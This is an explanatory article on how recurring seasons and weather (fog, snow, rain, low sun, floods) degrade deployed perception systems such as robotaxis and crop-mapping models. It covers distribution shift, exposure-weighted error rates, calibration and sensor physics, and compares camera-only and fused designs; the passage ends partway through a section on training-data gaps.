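# Seasonal and Weather-Related Failures of Deployed Perception Systems

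## What recurring weather and seasonal regimes are, and why they matter

A perception system consists of sensors and a computer model that turns their readings into a description of the world, such as the obstacles ahead of a car, the crop in a field or the edges of a runway. Many of these systems fail when a season or type of weather that was scarce in their training data returns. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026).

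### The basic terms

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous machine into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Perception covers the first two. In San Antonio, perception produced a warning of water, but the software then made the wrong decision. More often, perception itself is wrong, and the machine decides and acts on false information.

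Training data are the examples used to set a model's parameters. They usually include the right answers, as when people have drawn a box around every pedestrian in a set of street images. A training program adjusts the parameters to make the model's outputs match those answers. Developers hold back a separate set of examples, the test or validation data, to estimate how often the finished model makes mistakes. The estimate applies only to the mix of conditions in that set.

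A regime is a set of environmental conditions that lasts for hours to months and recurs, such as a morning of dense fog, a few weeks of low autumn sun at commuting time, or four months of snow cover. Exposure is the share of a system's operating time, miles or images that falls within a regime. A fleet that drives 2 million of its 100 million yearly miles on snow has a snow exposure of 2%.

The operating domain, which driving engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions for which a regulator or operator has approved a system. The training data may not cover all of these conditions. Hodge and colleagues draw the model's competence as a smaller area within the domain and use traffic signs to show the difference. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not recognise the sign if only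 a few training images contain it. Most seasonal failures resemble the second case, as when an operator has approved a system for January but its training images come from June.

### Conditions that return and events that do not

Drift is a change over time in the data that reach a model. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) formally defines recurring drift. Let D(S_a, S_b) be the distance between the states of the data at two different times, which is zero if the states are identical. Drift recurs if D(S_a, S_b) = 0 for some pair of different times. It is cyclical if there is a cycle of i states such that D(S_a, S_{a+i}) = 0 for every a. The paper's example is a city's weather, where the four seasons form the cycle (i = 4) and each winter matches the one before.

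Real weather fits the definition loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) distinguishes ordinary seasonality from a "reoccurring context", which returns at no fixed time. Fog, floods and blizzards are examples of the latter. Winters and growing seasons also never repeat exactly. In *Weakly Supervised Framework Considering Multi-temporal Information for Large-scale Cropland Mapping*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on satellite images from 2020 and applied it unchanged to 2021 in Hunan, southwest France and Kansas. It did no better than the best existing global land-cover map, which they attributed to differences in climate and planting between the two years. After further training on images from 2021, it beat that map by 1.8 to 2.9 points, depending on the measure.

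A recurring regime can be foreseeable even if it is not identical each time. The calendar gives the dates of low sun, climate records show how many snow days to expect in Detroit, and forecasts give hours or days of notice before a storm. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio on the day the robotaxi drove into the water.

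One-off changes cannot be anticipated in the way recurring ones can. Both kinds appear in dispatchers' notes on 2.57 million emergency calls in Spain's Valencia region between 2014 and 2025, which Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed in *dashi*. The notes shifted abruptly in late 2014, when the protocols and storage system changed. They also separate into warm and cold months. A developer working in early 2014 could have collected examples of winter notes but not of notes written under the new protocol.

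So when a recurring regime is missing from the training data, somebody either chose to leave it out or did not pay to include it. Including it can be expensive because developers must wait for snow, then send people and vehicles out in it, and Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Developers also choose which conditions to handle first. In October 2025, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions its cars already handled and snowier winters as work in progress. By November 2026, both Waymo and Tesla were bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area after operating largely in warmer places, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Starting in warm cities is defensible, but a company that does so knows it has postponed dealing with snowy winters.

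### How a season changes the data

A season can change how inputs such as images look, how often each correct answer occurs (such as "pedestrian" or "wheat"), or which answer is correct for a given input. Statisticians call these changes covariate shift, label shift and concept drift, respectively, and *Drift Happens* (2026) uses the same terms.

Covariate shift, the most familiar kind of distribution shift, occurs when P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on images from sunny days, with no cars in rain or snow, although the definition of a car is the same in all weather. Adding images of cars in snow to the training data is the obvious remedy.

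Label shift is a change in the mix of classes, P(Y). Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied 546 fixed wildlife cameras, where migration and the seasons change which animals appear. For each camera, they added up how much every species' share of the images changed from one interval of about 30 days to the next, then averaged over the record. The score was 0.77 at one camera and 0.12 at another. It counts each change twice, since one species' gain is another's loss, so about 39% of the mix turned over between intervals at the first camera and 6% at the second.

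When the proportions of species change with the season, the best classification of an identical image can change too. Suppose that deer make up 90% of a camera's summer images and wild boar 10%, and that a particular dark blur is three times as likely to appear in an image of a boar as in one of a deer. The odds on boar are 3 × 10/90, or one to three, so "deer" is the better guess. In autumn, boar arrive to feed on acorns and make up half the images. The odds for the same blur are then 3 × 50/50, or three to one in favour of boar. Because neither species looks any different, an operator who knows the autumn proportions can correct the model's outputs without collecting new images.

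Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same appearance comes to indicate something else. In Hunan, Wang and colleagues explain, farmers plant rice in early summer and harvest it in autumn, and the fields resemble bare land in winter and spring. A brown patch is therefore probably not cropland in July, but it may well be a fallow rice field in January. Adding more January images helps little because fallow fields and bare land look alike at that time. Images from the rest of the year do help. In the three study areas, models given a full year of images scored 3.5 to 5.2 points higher than models given only the best single season.

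These changes usually occur together. A snowfall whitens the street (covariate shift) and keeps cyclists at home (label shift). It also covers road and pavement with the same smooth white surface, so a texture that used to indicate "road" no longer does (concept drift).

### Exposure and the overall error rate

A system's overall error rate is an average over regimes, and exposure supplies the weights:

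overall error rate = Σ over regimes (exposure to the regime × error rate in the regime)

In this invented example, a driving system makes 1 error per 1,000 miles outside snow and 50 in snow. The table shows the same model under three amounts of snow, with all rates in errors per 1,000 miles.

| Snow exposure | Contribution of other miles | Contribution of snow | Overall rate | Snow's share of errors |
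|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a test set with no snow) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2% (the home city) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 20% (a new, snowier city) | 0.80 | 10.00 | 10.80 | 93% |

In the home city, half of all errors come from 2% of the miles. In general, a regime with k times the error rate of other conditions accounts for half of all errors when it makes up 1/(1 + k) of total exposure, or just under 2% for k = 50. Moving the same model to the new city multiplies its overall error rate by more than five.

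The case is realistic. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver gets snow every winter and Tampa almost never does, so an average over the warm cities would be a poor forecast for Denver. Even the figure of 10.8 assumes that snow in the new city is like snow at home. If the snow is deeper or the ploughs come later, the rate of 50 no longer applies.

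The formula also helps in deciding what to fix. In the home city, halving the error rate outside snow lowers the total from 1.98 to 1.49, and halving the error rate in snow lowers it to 1.48, so a developer might choose whichever is cheaper. In the new city, halving the error rate outside snow gives a total of 10.4, while halving the error rate in snow gives 5.8.

Yearly averages also hide when errors happen. An exposure of 2% is about seven days a year. If the home city's snow all falls in one week, the rate is 1 for 51 weeks and 50 for the other, so the yearly average of 1.98 doesn't match the rate in any week. The errors then come close together, in many vehicles at once. During a storm in November 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San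 Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Pausing service reduces the exposure term of the formula. A fleet that stays off flooded roads makes no errors on them, however bad its model is in floods. Waymo's interim remedy after San Antonio likewise narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive. But pausing leaves riders without service, and Waymo itself has argued that winter is when they need reliable transport most. Lowering the error rate within the regime keeps the service running but takes longer. It also requires knowing that rate, which is hard when all the evidence comes from 2% of the miles.

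### Measures of accuracy and calibration

Researchers rarely count errors per mile. For maps and images they use a few standard scores, most of which can be explained with one example. A satellite image has 1,000 pixels, of which 100 are cropland. A model marks 80 pixels as cropland, 60 of them correctly. It therefore misses 40 cropland pixels, wrongly marks 20 others as cropland and correctly leaves 880 unmarked.

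| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Right answers as a share of all answers | 940 / 1,000 = 0.94 |
| Precision | Share of the pixels marked as crop that are crop | 60 / 80 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of the crop pixels that the model finds | 60 / 100 = 0.60 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 120 / 180 = 0.67 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Overlap of predicted and true area divided by their combined area | 60 / 120 = 0.50 |

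Overall accuracy overstates a model's performance when one class dominates. A model that marked no cropland would still have an overall accuracy of 0.90 on this image, but an F1 of zero. In Hunan, Wang and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 86% for DeepLabV3+, a standard image-segmentation network, but a cropland F1 of 57%.

When there are several classes, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores with each class weighted equally. Macro-F1 and overall accuracy can rank the same results differently. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a crop-mapping model built on Prithvi, a satellite-image model from NASA and IBM, at 37 sites in 12 countries. The model had higher overall accuracy in Canada than in Europe (0.46 against 0.40) but lower macro-F1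 (0.16 against 0.25), because a few land-cover types dominate the Canadian scenes and the model did badly on the minor crops.

F1 and IoU also do not average over regimes the way error rates do. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 crop pixels in summer with 10 false alarms, and 1 of 10 in winter with 9 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.90 in summer and 0.10 in winter, but 0.83 on the pooled data because summer supplies most of the crop pixels. A reader who saw only the pooled score would not suspect the poor winter result. Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend computing scores season by season for this reason.

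The usual score for object detectors, which draw boxes around things, is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as a hit if its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. The evaluator ranks the boxes by the model's confidence and averages precision across recall levels. If an image has two pedestrians and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are a hit, a false alarm and a hit, precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second. The average precision for pedestrians is therefore 0.83. If the average precision for cyclists is 0.50, the mAP over the two classes is 0.67.

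All these scores measure whether answers are right. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and it is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bands by confidence (Kolluru and colleagues use 15), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. If 600 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

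At Kearney, Nebraska, Kolluru and colleagues ran the crop model on images from the growing season and again on off-season images. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.36, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.76, and ECE rose from 0.004 to 0.401. The off-season ECE equals the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so the model must have been overconfident in essentially every confidence band. Anyone who trusted the off-season map's confidence values would have expected about three in four pixels to be right, when little more than one in three were.

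## How fog, rain, snow and low sun degrade cameras, lidar and radar

Weather causes some perception failures before any model runs, by degrading the signal in the air or on the glass between an object and a sensor. Self-driving cars carry up to three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Lidar emits infrared laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points at measured distances. Radar times the echoes of radio waves a few millimetres long. The same fog or snowfall can blind one kind of sensor and barely affect another.

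### Cameras in fog

Fog droplets scatter part of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into it. Koschmieder's law, the standard optical model, describes both effects:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A is the brightness of the fog itself, lit by the sky. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the fog over the distance d, in metres. The attenuation coefficient β, per metre, is larger in thicker fog.

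When a dark coat and the pale wall behind it are at about the same distance from the camera, subtracting one pixel from the other cancels the A term and leaves I₁ − I₂ = t·(J₁ − J₂). Fog therefore reduces the difference between them to t times its clear-air value. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is 2.996/β. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) classifies air as foggy when β is at least about 0.003 per metre, a visibility of 1 km or less.

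*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses an extinction coefficient of β = 0.03 per metre for moderate fog, which gives a visibility of about 100 m. At 60 m, the transmission t is exp(−1.8), so 17% of the contrast remains. If a coat and the wall behind it differ by 100 steps on a camera's 256-step brightness scale in clear air, they differ by 17 in this fog. Software can restore the difference by multiplying it by six, but this also multiplies the sensor's noise by six. A difference of 17 steps is usually well above the noise, so much of the information at 60 m is still in the image, but a detector trained only on crisp edges may fail to use it.

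### Lidar in fog, snow and spray

Lidar light travels through fog to the target and back, so fog multiplies the strength of the echo by exp(−2βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the target. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) cites laboratory measurements that found no dependence of extinction on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility is below 500 m, so roughly the same β applies to cameras and lidar. In fog with β = 0.03 per metre, the echo from a target 60 m away has exp(−3.6), or about 3%, of its clear-air strength.

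Echoes also weaken with the square of distance in clear air, so an object at distance d in bad weather returns an echo as weak as the same object would at distance d·exp(βd) on a clear day.

| Distance in fog (β = 0.03) | Contrast the camera keeps | Lidar echo, share of clear-air strength | Clear-air distance with an equally weak echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% | 13 m |
| 30 m | 41% | 17% | 74 m |
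| 60 m | 17% | 3% | 363 m |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% | 2,000 m |

In clear air, the Velodyne HDL-64 lidar detects bright targets at up to 120 m and dark targets, which reflect 10% of the light, at up to 50 m. In fog with an extinction coefficient β of about 0.03 per metre, these ranges fall to about 38 m and 24 m, calculated by setting d·exp(βd) equal to each clear-air range and solving for d.

Measurements agree with the formula. Bijelic and colleagues put four lidars in a French fog chamber while a person moved reflecting panels away from them. When visibility was below 40 m, the lidars could no longer detect the bright panel at well under 25 m, compared with the formula's prediction of 22 m. The researchers judged such a range too short for an emergency stop.

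Fog also produces echoes of its own. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, write the signal from distance R, for a beam that meets a solid object at R₀, as proportional to

exp(−2βR)/R² × (fog backscatter at every R up to R₀ + the object's reflection at R₀)

Fog's echo would be strongest right next to the car, but the laser beam and the receiver's field of view do not fully overlap within the first metre or two, so the echo peaks a few metres out. The lidar normally reports the strongest peak. If the fog's peak is stronger than an object's, the lidar reports a false point near the car and misses the object behind it. This happens most often with distant objects. A beam pointing at open sky hits no solid object that could return a stronger echo. In one road scene from Hahner et al., a hill on the left kept the data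 there clean, while false points filled the open space to the right.

Adjusting a lidar's settings can help, but only partly. Some lidars can report the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest, and the last echo more often comes from the solid object. Bijelic and colleagues found that the last echo matched the clear-air scan better than the strongest did, but it did not increase the distance at which the lidar could detect their panels. More laser power reached further into fog but could saturate the receiver in clear air. Raising the noise threshold removed real points along with false ones.

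The formulas assume uniform fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) used a fog machine to put patches of fog between a lidar and parked vehicles. The beams lost different amounts of light, so parts of the vehicles disappeared from the lidar data while others remained. A detector designed to recognize whole cars then receives data for only parts of them.

Snowflakes also return echoes, but snow is more complicated than fog. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors trained on clear-weather scans, using 30,104 labelled cars from winters in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Flakes made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points in a scan. The detectors found cars more reliably as the snowfall grew heavier. Filtering out the flakes raised the scores by an average of 6.7% but did not change that trend.

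The number of lidar points per car rose with heavier snowfall (a correlation of 0.82). Yang and Bos attribute this to snow on the bodywork, which makes a car bulkier and scatters light back to the sensor, whereas glossy paint reflects a slanting beam away. The result compares heavy snow with light snow, so it does not show that snow is harmless. It also covers only cars and may not apply to moving pedestrians, who collect little snow.

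In winter, exhaust condenses into white clouds behind vehicles, and lidar detectors can mistake these clouds for solid objects. The colder the air, the more lidar points land on the cloud and the fewer on the vehicle. Spray behind a fast car on a wet road has the same effect, and it will remain a problem after electric cars eventually eliminate exhaust. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2022) identifies exhaust by looking behind each vehicle for points that float above the ground and reflect almost no light. On 1,380 city scans, 92% of the points this method flagged were exhaust, and it caught 75% of all exhaust points.

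### Radar

Particles scatter a wave strongly when they are about as large as its wavelength or larger. Panwar and colleagues report that fog droplets measure 1 to 40 micrometres, while lidar wavelengths are 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres and the wavelength of 77 GHz car radar is about 4 millimetres. Fog therefore scatters lidar strongly, but even its largest droplets are about a hundred times smaller than the radar wavelength, so radar passes through with negligible loss. Raindrops can be millimetres across, so radar may not pass through heavy rain as easily. Wet snow or ice on the cover in front of a radar can also block it.

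Radar's drawback is its coarse resolution. The radar used for K-Radar, a large South Korean dataset of driving in bad weather, divides the view into steps of about 1° horizontally and 0.8° vertically. At 60 m each cell is about a metre wide and 85 cm high, wider than a pedestrian. The lidar that Yang and Bos used takes a reading every 0.17°, or 18 cm at that distance. In *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar*, Hamilton and Heckman (2026) considered the vertical measurement so coarse that they discarded it and kept only the strongest echo at each distance and direction, a common step in the field. Without height, a detector has trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a sign gantry above the road. Radar also cannot detect the text on signs, lane paint or the colour of a traffic light. It can measure how fast an object is approaching, which *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*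 (2026) counts among its main strengths.

### Low sun

Glare follows a timetable. The sun's height above the horizon, h, depends on the latitude φ, the date and the hour:

sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

The date enters through the declination δ, which runs from −23.4° in late December through zero at the equinoxes to +23.4° in late June. The hour enters through H, which is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon. The sun's compass direction a, counted from north, then follows in the morning from

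cos a = (sin δ − sin h · sin φ) / (cos h · cos φ)

and the evening mirrors it in the west. The sun stands inside a level, forward-facing camera's frame if its direction is within half the camera's horizontal field of view of the road's bearing and its height is less than half the vertical field of view. For Detroit, at 42.3° north, the formulas give:

| Date | Direction at sunrise | Direction at 10° high | Time between the two | Height at noon |
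|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late December | 123° | 135° | 69 min | 24° |
| Equinoxes | 90° | 99° | 54 min | 48° |
| Late June | 57° | 67° | 61 min | 71° |

A car driving due east in late March or late September has the rising sun directly ahead from about 7:30 to 8:30, when many people are driving to work. In December the sun is more than 30° to the right of that road, and roads running south-east are the worst affected. Further north, low sun can be a problem even at midday. In Copenhagen the December sun reaches only 11° above the horizon at noon, so drivers heading south have it in front of them.

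The sun often causes the worst reflections inside a camera lens when it is near or just outside the edge of the view, according to *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025). The paper's test plan for a camera that watches a truck reverse to a loading dock adds the sun's position to the operating domain. It also calls for tests with real equipment, since simulated glare gives unreliable results.

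Fog reduces contrast in camera images, whereas direct sun erases it by driving pixels to their maximum value, and software cannot recover the lost detail. The position of the glare therefore matters. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) added artificial glare and dark patches to images for AutoVLA, a model that turns camera images directly into a driving plan. With clear images, 16.1% of its plans ended in a collision. Glare over the hazard raised the rate to 19.9% and a dark patch over it to 20.9%, while the same disturbances on the far side of the frame changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In the scenes where only the patch caused a crash, 92% of the plans covered more distance than the clear-image plan, by an average of 5.4 m, whereas a careful driver who cannot see would slow down.

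### Snow cover, wet roads, standing water and dirty lenses

Formulas for the atmosphere don't describe changes to surfaces, such as snow cover. Snow on the road hides lane markings from cameras and lidar, which detect paint by its brightness, and radar can't detect paint at all. A car must then locate itself using a stored map and landmarks that stand above the snow. Snow also rounds off kerbs and adds bulk to parked cars. The added bulk can help lidar, as in Michigan, but snow can hide the windows, wheels and lights that a camera model may use to recognize cars.

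A wet road reflects headlights, brake lights and sometimes whole vehicles, which appear upside down in camera images. It also reflects low sun into the lower half of the image, where other cars appear. Lidar beams that hit the wet surface at a shallow angle reflect forward instead of returning to the sensor, leaving gaps in the measured road surface.

Cameras, lidar and radar do not directly measure the depth of standing water. A camera records the surface, often with the sky reflected in it. Any echoes that lidar and radar receive also come mostly from the surface. Software can estimate depth indirectly by comparing the waterline with a stored map of the road's height or with the wheels of parked cars. In San Antonio, the Waymo car detected the floodwater, but detecting water locates it without measuring its depth.

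Mud, droplets and ice on a lens differ from fog because they block near and far objects alike and stay until something removes them. In *Hidden Hazards*, AutoVLA's collision rate was 16.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the clear-image rate, when severe glare covered only the latest of its four input images. The rate was 20.9% when glare covered all four. Earlier images can compensate for a brief loss of sight, but not for ice on a lens, which obscures those images too.

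Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted K-Radar's 58 driving sequences by the state of the camera image. They rated 21 as clean and 28 as partly obscured. Snow, rain or fog covered the whole image in the other 9, and no object was visible.

### What detectors lose on real images

Mahin, Das and colleagues published the most direct recent measurement, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, in November 2026. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam footage, then tested them, without further training, on ACDC, a set of Swiss street images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors common in vehicles. The others were Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, and DETR, which uses the transformer architecture.

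Detectors performed worst at night, when mean average precision (mAP) fell by 50% to 63%, depending on the detector, compared with 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. Nighttime scores fell by 22% to 34% for cars and 35% to 49% for people, but by 77% to 88% for buses and 73% to 91% for trucks. Scores for buses also fell by more than half in rain.

The figures for buses and trucks are uncertain because the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each of the three YOLO models detected 5 of the 22 trucks. Since mAP weights every class equally, those 22 trucks determine a quarter of the night score. The next table shows the recalculated result for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five models, using only cars and people, which are much more numerous.

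| Condition | Test images | mAP, all four classes | Change from clear | mAP, cars and people | Change from clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3,563 | 0.68 | | 0.74 | |
| Fog | 490 | 0.69 | +1% | 0.70 | −5% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 0.52 | −24% | 0.64 | −14% |
| Snow | 496 | 0.52 | −24% | 0.71 | −4% |
| Night | 487 | 0.32 | −54% | 0.53 | −27% |

Night still causes the largest loss, but it is half as large, and snow causes almost none. The loss in snow comes almost entirely from 68 buses and 173 trucks.

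The clear images and the bad-weather images also come from different countries and cameras. Swiss city buses do not look much like American ones, so some of the loss on buses may be unrelated to rain. Testing on ACDC's clear-weather images of the same places would have separated the two effects. The small losses in fog do not prove that fog has little effect on detection, because nobody measured how thick the fog in ACDC was. At a visibility of 500 m, Koschmieder's law leaves 84% of the contrast at 30 m, a reduction that would affect few detectors.

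Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration. The YOLO models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 or less in every condition. DETR's rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, but its clear-weather mAP of 0.28 suggests that it had not trained for long enough. The ECE here covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so the low YOLO figures do not account for objects the models missed.

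In this study, a model's size and age made little difference to how much of its clear-weather performance it kept. Averaged over the four conditions, the smallest YOLO model kept 73% of its clear-weather mAP, the two larger ones kept 75%, and the older Faster R-CNN kept 80%.

Much larger models do better in absolute terms. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, drove a car with five cameras along four kinds of route and labelled 750 images by hand, 30 for each of 25 combinations of route and condition. They compared YOLOv8 with Co-DETR, a large transformer detector, and SAM3, a general model that finds objects matching a text prompt. None had trained on their images. Their score is a stricter mAP, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it does not compare directly with the figures above. Averaging their results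 over the four routes gives:

| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35 | 60 | 59 |
| Fog | 33 | 58 | 61 |
| Rain | 37 | 60 | 58 |
| Snow | 35 | 56 | 54 |
| Low light | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| No light | 25 | 31 | 45 |
| Mean | 34 | 53 | 56 |

All three models do worst in darkness. SAM3's score fell the least, to 23% below its score in the other five conditions, compared with 29% for YOLOv8 and 46% for Co-DETR. On an unlit highway, where speed adds motion blur, even SAM3 scored only 27. Each figure in the table is based on 120 images, so differences of a few points mean little. On the campus route, the only one with an ordinary daylight baseline, SAM3 scored 50 in good light and 69 in fog, which must reflect what was in the images. SAM3 is also too slow to run in a moving car. Larger models therefore score considerably higher in the worst conditions, but mostly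 on hardware that cars do not carry. The evidence that they lose a smaller share of their performance in bad weather is thin, except in the dark.

General-purpose AI models that accept images often misjudge how well a sensor can observe an object. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, gave 14 existing models questions about K-Radar scenes, with the lidar and radar data drawn as maps from above. When asked how well a given sensor could observe a given object, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54%. Gemini's lead may be inflated because Yan and colleagues had used it to refine the reference labels, although people checked the questions afterwards. Weather made no consistent difference to either model. GPT-5, for example, scored 40% in normal weather, 38% in fog and 48% in snow. When visibility was poor, GPT-5 chose the cautious action 92% of the time and Gemini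 nearly 100%, but they identified the risky object or area, which a vehicle must locate to steer around it, only 53% and 68% of the time.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla is the best-known company to rely on cameras alone, and US regulators have investigated crashes of its cars in glare and fog. The argument for its approach is that signs, signals, lane paint and brake lights convey information through colour and shape, which only a camera records. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, so a carmaker can collect training images from its customers. Using one kind of sensor avoids having to resolve conflicts between different kinds. People also drive by sight, and slow down when they see less.

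Some of the evidence above supports the view that bad-weather failures are mainly a software problem that more data and computing power will solve. In uniform fog, a camera keeps more of its signal at a given distance than lidar does (17% against 3% at 60 m). SAM3 scored 56 against YOLOv8's 34 without a new sensor, so small detectors leave a good deal of the information in the image unused.

However, the tests do not show that such a car would slow down enough. In fog with 100 m visibility, a car that recognises an obstacle at 60 m, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road can stop in time from about 80 km/h. If it recognises the obstacle only at 24 m, the safe speed is under 50 km/h. A camera-only system is safe in fog if it can estimate how far ahead it will recognise obstacles and slows accordingly. AutoVLA evidently did not do this, since it drove further when the hazard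 disappeared.

The case for combining sensors, known as fusion, is that they fail for different reasons. Darkness does not affect lidar or radar, which supply their own illumination, and fog droplets barely affect radar. Park and colleagues compared several combinations on K-Radar data recorded in real bad weather. The scores below are average precision for locating sedans in a bird's-eye view, at an IoU of 0.5. CRN was designed for camera and radar, and L4DR for lidar and radar.

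| System | Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | Camera, radar | 40 | 66 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| CRN with lidar added | All three | 71 | 87 | 67 | 49 | 66 |
| L4DR | Lidar, radar | 77 | 90 | 78 | 54 | 78 |
| L4DR with camera added | All three | 77 | 89 | 78 | 53 | 78 |
| L4DR with camera and RAF | All three | 82 | 94 | 83 | 60 | 82 |

Every system scored higher in fog than in normal weather, presumably because the foggy drives had easier traffic, so it is more useful to compare systems in the same weather. Adding lidar to CRN gained 25 points overall. Adding a camera to L4DR in the obvious way gained nothing overall, and it lowered the score from 59 to 56 in sequences where no objects were visible to the camera. In those sequences, adding a camera also lowered the score of 3D-LRF, another lidar and radar system, from 39 to 25. A blinded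 camera still sends the detector noise, which the detector processes as if it were valid data.

RAF, the method of Park and colleagues, deals with this by estimating how reliable each part of the camera image is and reducing the weight of unreliable parts, to no less than 20% of normal. In the blinded sequences, it restored the two systems' scores to 59 and 38. People had to label each drive's images as clean, mixed or obscured to train this estimate. When the detector had to learn reliability from its detection errors alone, L4DR's overall score dropped from 79 to 76. Fusion therefore answers the objection about disagreeing sensors only if the system has been trained to recognise when each one is unreliable. Even with fusion, a large gap remains in heavy snow, where the best system in the table scored 60.

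Those scores come from systems that had been trained on such weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that the usual data splits put the same types of weather in both training and test sets. Hamilton and Heckman kept fog and light snow out of training. They had a language model list the objects in a scene from either radar or camera data, and scored the lists by F1. The camera version fell to 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and more than 90% of the objects it listed were not in the scene. Radar stayed above 0.44 throughout. But the data for each condition came from a single drive, and the camera version had skipped a training stage that the best radar versions received, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about cameras in general.

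Gohari and colleagues conclude that cameras need help from lidar or radar, although they tested neither. None of these studies compares a model as strong as SAM3 with a good fused system on the same foggy or snowy frames, which would settle most of the dispute. Until someone does, it is sensible to separate conditions by whether the information reaches the camera. In thin fog, light snow or rain it mostly does, and a better camera model may be enough. A better model can't help when the sun saturates the pixels, ice covers the lens, or fog cuts visibility below the car's stopping distance. A wiper or a heater can clear the lens, but with saturated pixels or thick fog the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

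## Why training data lack some seasons and weather, and what adding data achieves

To train better models for bad weather, developers need images of it, and most have few.

### How the gaps arise

Waymo spent its first years of service in warm, dry places such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Robert Chen, the company's product lead for weather, told The Verge that snow often makes up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent (Hawkins, 2025, *Is Waymo ready for winter?*). In the same month, Waymo reported tens of thousands of snowy miles, mostly from test drives, and more than 100 million driverless miles. Snowy miles would be less than 0.1% of the two combined. Waymo says the driverless total has since passed 200 million, so the snowy miles must double to keep their share.

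Pausing service for safety also keeps snow out of the data. In 2025 a Waymo spokesman told Smart Cities Dive that the company would pause service when snowfall was beyond what its cars could handle. Cars that are out of service don't record snow, so the company has to send out test cars to collect that data. Westword reported that by March 2026 Waymo had videos of its cars driving in snow in six cities, including Denver, Detroit and New York.

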